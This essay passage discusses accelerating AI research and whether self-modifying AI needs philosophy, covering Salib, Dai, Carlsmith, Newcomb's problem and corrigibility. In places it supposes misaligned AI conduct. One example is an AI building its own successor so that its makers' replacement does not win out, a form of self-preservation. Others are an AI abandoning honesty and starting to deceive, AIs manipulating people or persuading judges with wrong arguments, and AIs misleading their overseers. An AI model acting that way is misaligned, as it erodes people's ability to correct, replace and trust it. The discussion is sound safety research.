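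METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best evidence of what is happening. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and had observed no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details would show other companies how to go faster.

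Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to models trained to reason at length. AI agents were doing little research then. The blogger thezvi, who finds METR's conclusion convincing, acknowledges that some of Anthropic's recent gain may come from catching up with OpenAI.

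Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with OpenAI's records of real work. Between June and October, the length of task that agents completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is a reason to doubt that agents will soon run long projects alone, but it doesn't contradict METR, since agents can speed up research by doing many short tasks.

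CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data may not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, suppose in the returns model that agents take over enough work to cut the time for a doubling from 12 months to six. The next two doublings would take 4.8 and 3.8 months if *r* = 1.5, and about 8 and 11 months if *r* = 0.7. Progress initially doubles in speed in both cases, and a laboratory that keeps buying chips might not notice the difference for years.

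## Whether self-modification needs philosophical understanding

The AI agents that now help to train new models do so without having settled what knowledge is or what makes a goal worth pursuing. Critical rationalists nevertheless put philosophy first among the things an AGI should learn, and some AI safety researchers doubt that a machine could safely rewrite itself without it. People who say that self-improvement needs philosophy may mean any of three things:

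- A mind needs philosophy to become much more capable.
- A mind needs philosophy to keep its goals while it changes.
- A mind needs philosophy to judge changes that no test can check.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a program might make itself twice as fast without any philosophical understanding, but end up with a different goal.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, uses "philosophy" broadly to mean whatever people do when they try to answer a question they have no established method for answering. This section uses the word in the same sense.

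### Does philosophy make a mind more capable?

Critical rationalists expect that understanding how guessing and criticism work would make a mind better at everything else. They also think a bad idea can hold back a mind however fast it runs, and astronomy provides an example. For about two thousand years, astronomers assumed that planets moved in circles or combinations of circles. When a prediction was wrong, they could add another circle. Enough circles can fit almost any path, so faster calculation would only have helped them add circles sooner. Around 1600, Johannes Kepler built a model of Mars's orbit that disagreed with some observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He treated this as a refutation instead of patching the model, and eventually found that the orbit was an ellipse.

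If ideas matter this much, so does education. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* recommends raising an AGI according to a parenting theory called Taking Children Seriously. Its supporters think parents should persuade children with arguments and accept that the child may be right. They believe that forcing children to do things damages their ability to reason, and the post predicts that bad parenting would harm an AGI in the same way. In another LessWrong discussion, a critical rationalist compared AGIs to children who form their own culture on a desert island, avoiding some of our mistakes but making new ones.

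Someone objected that an AGI's rationality would depend on its design, since programmers could build biases into its algorithms. The critical rationalist answered that a mind capable of learning anything can learn to correct the biases it starts with. That may be true of most biases, but not of one that makes the mind ignore criticism. Critical rationalists have reason to accept this exception, because they think static memes survive by disabling people's ability to criticise them. Both the design and the education of an AGI could therefore have lasting effects.

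The claim that philosophy is the main way to think better is harder to defend. When a critical rationalist wrote on LessWrong that knowing how thinking works enables people to think better, a critic replied that a morning coffee does too. To justify putting philosophy first, its supporters would have to show that its effect is large, that it suits the task, and that the same effort wouldn't be better used elsewhere. The critic also asked how anyone could know that the breakthrough to AGI would come from epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

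The critical rationalists' own theory makes this challenge hard to meet. If everyone who learns is already guessing and criticising, people can use the method without knowing the theory. James Lind, for example, compared treatments for scurvy almost two centuries before Popper published his account of science. To test what the theory adds, researchers could teach it to one group of students, teach statistics to another, and compare how well each group solves new problems.

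AI provides some indirect evidence. Meta-TTL learned better once it had rules for judging advice. Such rules are epistemology on a small scale, but the system found them by trial and error, without a general theory. The post's author also thought that nobody could build an AI without critical rationalism. OpenAI's model has since proved important theorems, though critical rationalism played no evident part in its design. A critical rationalist could reply that this model isn't an AGI, but AI has still come this far without their philosophy.

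The case for philosophy is better where people lack the right concepts. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes philosophical reasoning as the ability to find useful ways of dividing a subject into higher-level concepts. Physicists mostly don't need it, because earlier philosophical work defined their field. Dai similarly argues that because philosophy is so slow, people stopped using it to answer scientific questions one by one and instead used it to work out how to do science.

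Such a discovery helps with all later work, but later learners can use the method without repeating the philosophy. An AI trained on human writing starts with the concepts and methods people have already developed. It could improve a great deal within existing fields before it needed to create a new one.

### An AI's own alignment problem

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends. Many writers expect an AI to improve itself as soon as it can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees, but warns that the AI may not change in ways we would like.

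The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI about to build a better one faces an alignment problem of its own, and has the same reasons as people to hold back. When he writes about what an AI fears or wants, he is only describing how it would act.

Suppose an AI's goal is to make paper clips. The simplest way to give its successor this goal is to copy the objective function, the formula that scored the AI's performance in training. But if the formula rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal, and the successor will be better at competing.

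The AI could avoid this by making both systems share one score. However, it may not have learned the goal the formula describes. In an experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training always included more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It seemed to have learned to value keys for their own sake.

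Similarly, the paper clip AI might have learned to value bending metal. If its successor discovered that casting clips from molten metal earned a higher score, the successor might come to value casting. An AI that valued bending would consider this a failure, even though the successor would be an improvement according to the formula. To prevent this change in values, the AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of weights, which people can't yet do reliably for the AIs they build.

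An AI that modifies itself faces the same danger. It could save its old version in case a change went wrong, but Salib points out in a forum comment that a new version with different goals would not want to go back. The old version, or some other judge, would have to stay in control until it had finished checking the new one.

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it learns to recognise the risk from a misaligned AI, improve itself and align the improved version. If it learned alignment first, it could improve itself without pause. He thinks it is more likely to recognise the risk first, because most people can understand that risk and very few can build a better AI. He expects alignment to come last, because there are probably many more ways to make an AI more capable than to make one both more capable and aligned. He therefore predicts that AIs with roughly human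 abilities will stop improving themselves until they have solved alignment, at least if the choice is theirs.

An AI could avoid this problem by choosing changes that pose little risk to its goals, such as moving to faster chips. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe, although he thinks a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. An AI might also accept a large risk if waiting were worse. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI expects its makers to replace it with a model that has a 10 percent chance of sharing its goals, while a successor of its own design would have a 40 percent chance. Other things being equal, it should build the successor, even though the successor probably won't share its goals.

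His prediction also assumes an AI that has goals of its own and cares about keeping them. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a more capable model, even though models like it can explain the dangers of misaligned AI. Being able to see the danger therefore does not automatically make an AI hold back. But Sonnet 5 did the training because researchers asked it to, and there is no sign that it saw the other model as a threat to any goal of its own, so we can't infer from the experiment what an AI would do if it were acting on its own behalf.

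Most of what Salib's AI lacks is technical knowledge, such as how to read goals from weights. Löb's theorem adds a logical obstacle for machines that require proof. Neither problem is mainly philosophical. A philosophical problem arises when an AI knows exactly what its goal is, but the goal contains a concept that no longer fits what the AI knows about the world.

### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

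An agent understands its goal in terms of its world-model, the set of concepts it uses to represent its surroundings. One of the main ways to become smarter is to adopt a better world-model, but the new model may have nothing that exactly matches a concept in the goal. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

Doctors went through something similar in the twentieth century. They could once treat a person as alive while the heart was beating, because the heart and the brain normally stopped working within minutes of each other. Then ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped, and heart-lung machines kept brains alive while surgeons stopped the heart. Doctors could not determine by measurement which organ had mattered all along. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting permanent loss of brain function as death, and many countries later adopted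 some version of that rule.

A hospital AI might have the goal of keeping as many patients alive as possible, with a beating heart as its concept of life. It has one ventilator and two patients who will both go into cardiac arrest without it. One has permanently lost all brain function. The other has pneumonia and would recover. Under the AI's original concept, it keeps one patient alive whichever it treats. If it learns modern neurology and redefines life as brain function, only treating the patient with pneumonia counts as keeping someone alive.

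The AI could keep the old concept, but then its better understanding of the brain would not help it choose. It could look for a new concept that matches its past judgments, but heartbeat and brain function would both match nearly all of them. It could also ask the people who gave it the goal. That seems the best option, though when doctors first faced this question, they had to work out an answer.

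The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that some questions of this kind have no true answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he suggests that whether people keep applying a concept after their picture of the world changes may depend partly on dispositions particular to them. An AI with different dispositions could then interpret the same goal differently without making a factual or logical error.

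Carlsmith also argues that the hardest cases may matter less. If someone who values life can't decide whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, the features that make the case doubtful may also make it less important. That is plausible for the program, but not for the patient on the ventilator, whose life mattered as much as anyone's before the injury.

Only some self-modifications require a mind to use philosophy to keep its goals. An AI doesn't need philosophy if it only adds memory or speeds up its code. But if it replaces the concepts in its goals, it has to decide what the goals now mean, and it can decide badly without realizing that it is making a decision.

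Philosophy can also make goals less stable. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty might decide on further reflection that the commitment is misguided, and start deceiving people. Dai raises a more general worry in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so he thinks the right attitude for now is to be uncertain or even confused about them. An AI good at philosophy would presumably share this uncertainty, which is hard to combine with a firm commitment to the values its makers chose.

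### An agent that rewrites its decision rule

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, offers an example simple enough to calculate. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor examines an agent and then fills two boxes. An open box always contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The average winnings are:

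One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause. The predictor has already decided what to put in the boxes by the time the agent chooses, so taking both can't change their contents and always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. The agent therefore takes both, and usually finds the closed box empty.

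Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it. The rewrite will affect the prediction, so by its own theory, the agent should become one that takes one box. The change is worth $979,000 on average. The agent can see this from the calculation above, without any new philosophical insight.

However, the agent will make this change only for predictions that come after the rewrite. Suppose one predictor examines it at 9 a.m., it rewrites itself at 10, a second predictor examines it at 11, and it faces both pairs of boxes at noon. Nothing it does at 10 can affect the 9 a.m. prediction. It will therefore design its new self to take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. If both predictors can foresee rewrites, so that they are still right 99 percent of the time, the average winnings are:

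| Agent | First predictor | Second predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist, no rewrite | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Causal decision theorist, rewritten at 10 a.m. | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent that always takes one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence of what the predictor did, would take one box both times. The causal decision theorist will not become this agent by rewriting itself again, because the 9 a.m. prediction will always be in the past. The causal decision theorist's starting philosophy has shaped what it becomes, even though it could change all of its code.

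It also wouldn't see the lower total as a mistake. It would say that, given what was already in the first predictor's boxes, taking both brought in $1,000 more than taking one would have. Experiments can't settle the disagreement. If researchers repeat the whole procedure many times, starting with the predictor's examination, agents that take one box win $979,000 more on average. If the researchers instead fix the contents of the boxes and compare the two choices, taking both always wins $1,000 more. Both sides accept these results but disagree about which comparison to judge a decision by.

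When a system learns by trial and error, whoever designs the outer loop answers the philosophical question by choosing how to score agents, perhaps without realising it. Agents will learn to take one box if the loop scores them on the whole procedure, and both if it compares choices after the boxes have been filled.

No one has built a predictor like the one in the problem, but a program faces a similar situation when it negotiates with another program that can read its code. Carlsmith thinks AIs that approach decision theory in the wrong way could cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

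### Judging changes without a test

Dai thinks much of philosophy is like this. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he compares it to a computer that prints an answer but may revise it later. If the computer can solve the problem, it will eventually print the right answer and stop revising it, but it never signals that it has finished. While a proof can end an argument in mathematics, someone may always find another objection in philosophy, so no one can be sure which answer is final.

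A self-improvement loop therefore has no clear test of whether its philosophical reasoning has improved. One option is to train a model to imitate good philosophers. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides what philosophers do into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how they do both. A model might learn from examples how to evaluate ideas. But there is little data on how people come up with new ones, and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's mind. So a model could imitate the judgments of today's philosophers without acquiring their ability to improve.

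Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, lists five ways in which AI might still turn out well:

1. People solve the important philosophical problems and program in the answers.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. AIs learn philosophical reasoning from people, or use simulated people to solve the problems.
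4. Humanity stops technological progress for thousands or millions of years to think.
5. AIs remain corrigible, or open to correction by their users, and keep people safe until they have found the answers.

Dai thinks something could easily go wrong with each of these. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AIs, because they could help people with the remaining problems. Dai feared that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy, because engineers can push AI hard and detect failures by experiment, while philosophers have no equivalent. Shah replied that AIs would probably have much the same mix of abilities as people, and could learn from the large amount of philosophy already online. Dai accepted that this might happen, since people became able to do philosophy for reasons nobody understands, but he asked how anyone would know whether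 such an AI was helping or misleading them.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed a similar question with his colleague Jessica Taylor. He thought wrong answers in the near future, for example about how to trade speed against safety, would probably not destroy much value. Taylor asked whether he also thought people could build an aligned AGI without solving the philosophical problems of knowledge and agency. Christiano said they could probably do it without finding a good decision theory, but would need to solve some problems, such as defining corrigibility precisely.

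Even if an AGI's makers postpone choosing a decision theory for cases like Newcomb's problem, the AGI will still make decisions by some rule, and it may preserve that rule's flaws when it rewrites itself. People can safely leave the question open only if they can still correct the AGI once they have a better answer. That makes corrigibility more urgent than decision theory, as Christiano's answer implies.

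Carlsmith also thinks people can leave most philosophical problems for later, without even knowing how they will eventually be solved, as long as they take the next few steps well. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. It needs a perfect concept of honesty only if it tries to be as honest as possible, because such extreme effort pushes the concept into strange cases.

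His main exception is manipulation. People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a highly capable AI could predict how someone would react to almost anything it might say. It can't always ask the person what is acceptable, because if it knows that one wording of the question will get a yes and another will get a no, its choice of wording steers the answer. People also can't wait for AIs to help them solve this problem, because they would be relying on advice from AIs that might be manipulating them.

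In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai argues that the available methods for teaching an AI philosophy may not be good enough. Getting people to write examples or judge answers is slow and expensive, and a very capable AI might convince its judges with wrong arguments. It is also unclear whose philosophy the AI should learn. People disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, but no group has an obvious right to impose its tradition on everyone else.

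Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?* The blogger sees about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick. People can also recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers could therefore select AIs that reason somewhat better than they do, those AIs could select still better ones, and so on.

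The plan requires each generation to recognise better reasoning, and mistakes could accumulate. If each of ten generations has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious error that later ones fail to notice, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them where they agree. This would help if their errors were independent, but AIs that learned from the same human writing might agree because they shared the same mistakes.

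The blogger's preferred plan comes from the AI researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs that differ in how they reason, for example in how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity. They would test each AI on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask the ones that did best the philosophical questions. The plan tests the way of reasoning that produces the philosophical answers, so developers would not have to test those answers directly.

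Shulman's plan assumes that good reasoning carries over from one kind of question to the other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes one reason to expect this. Williamson, a philosopher, thinks that philosophy is a science much like any other, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. But models that are very good at mathematics and programming did poorly on TASTE's test of research judgment.

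Checkable questions could expose an AI that reasons badly in general. They are less useful for choosing between AIs that reason equally well about facts but differ in their values or how they make decisions. A causal and an evidential decision theorist could get the same scores in physics and forecasting, and would predict the same winnings for every agent in Newcomb's problem. Their answers would give the developers no reason to prefer one to the other, although the two would rewrite themselves into different agents.
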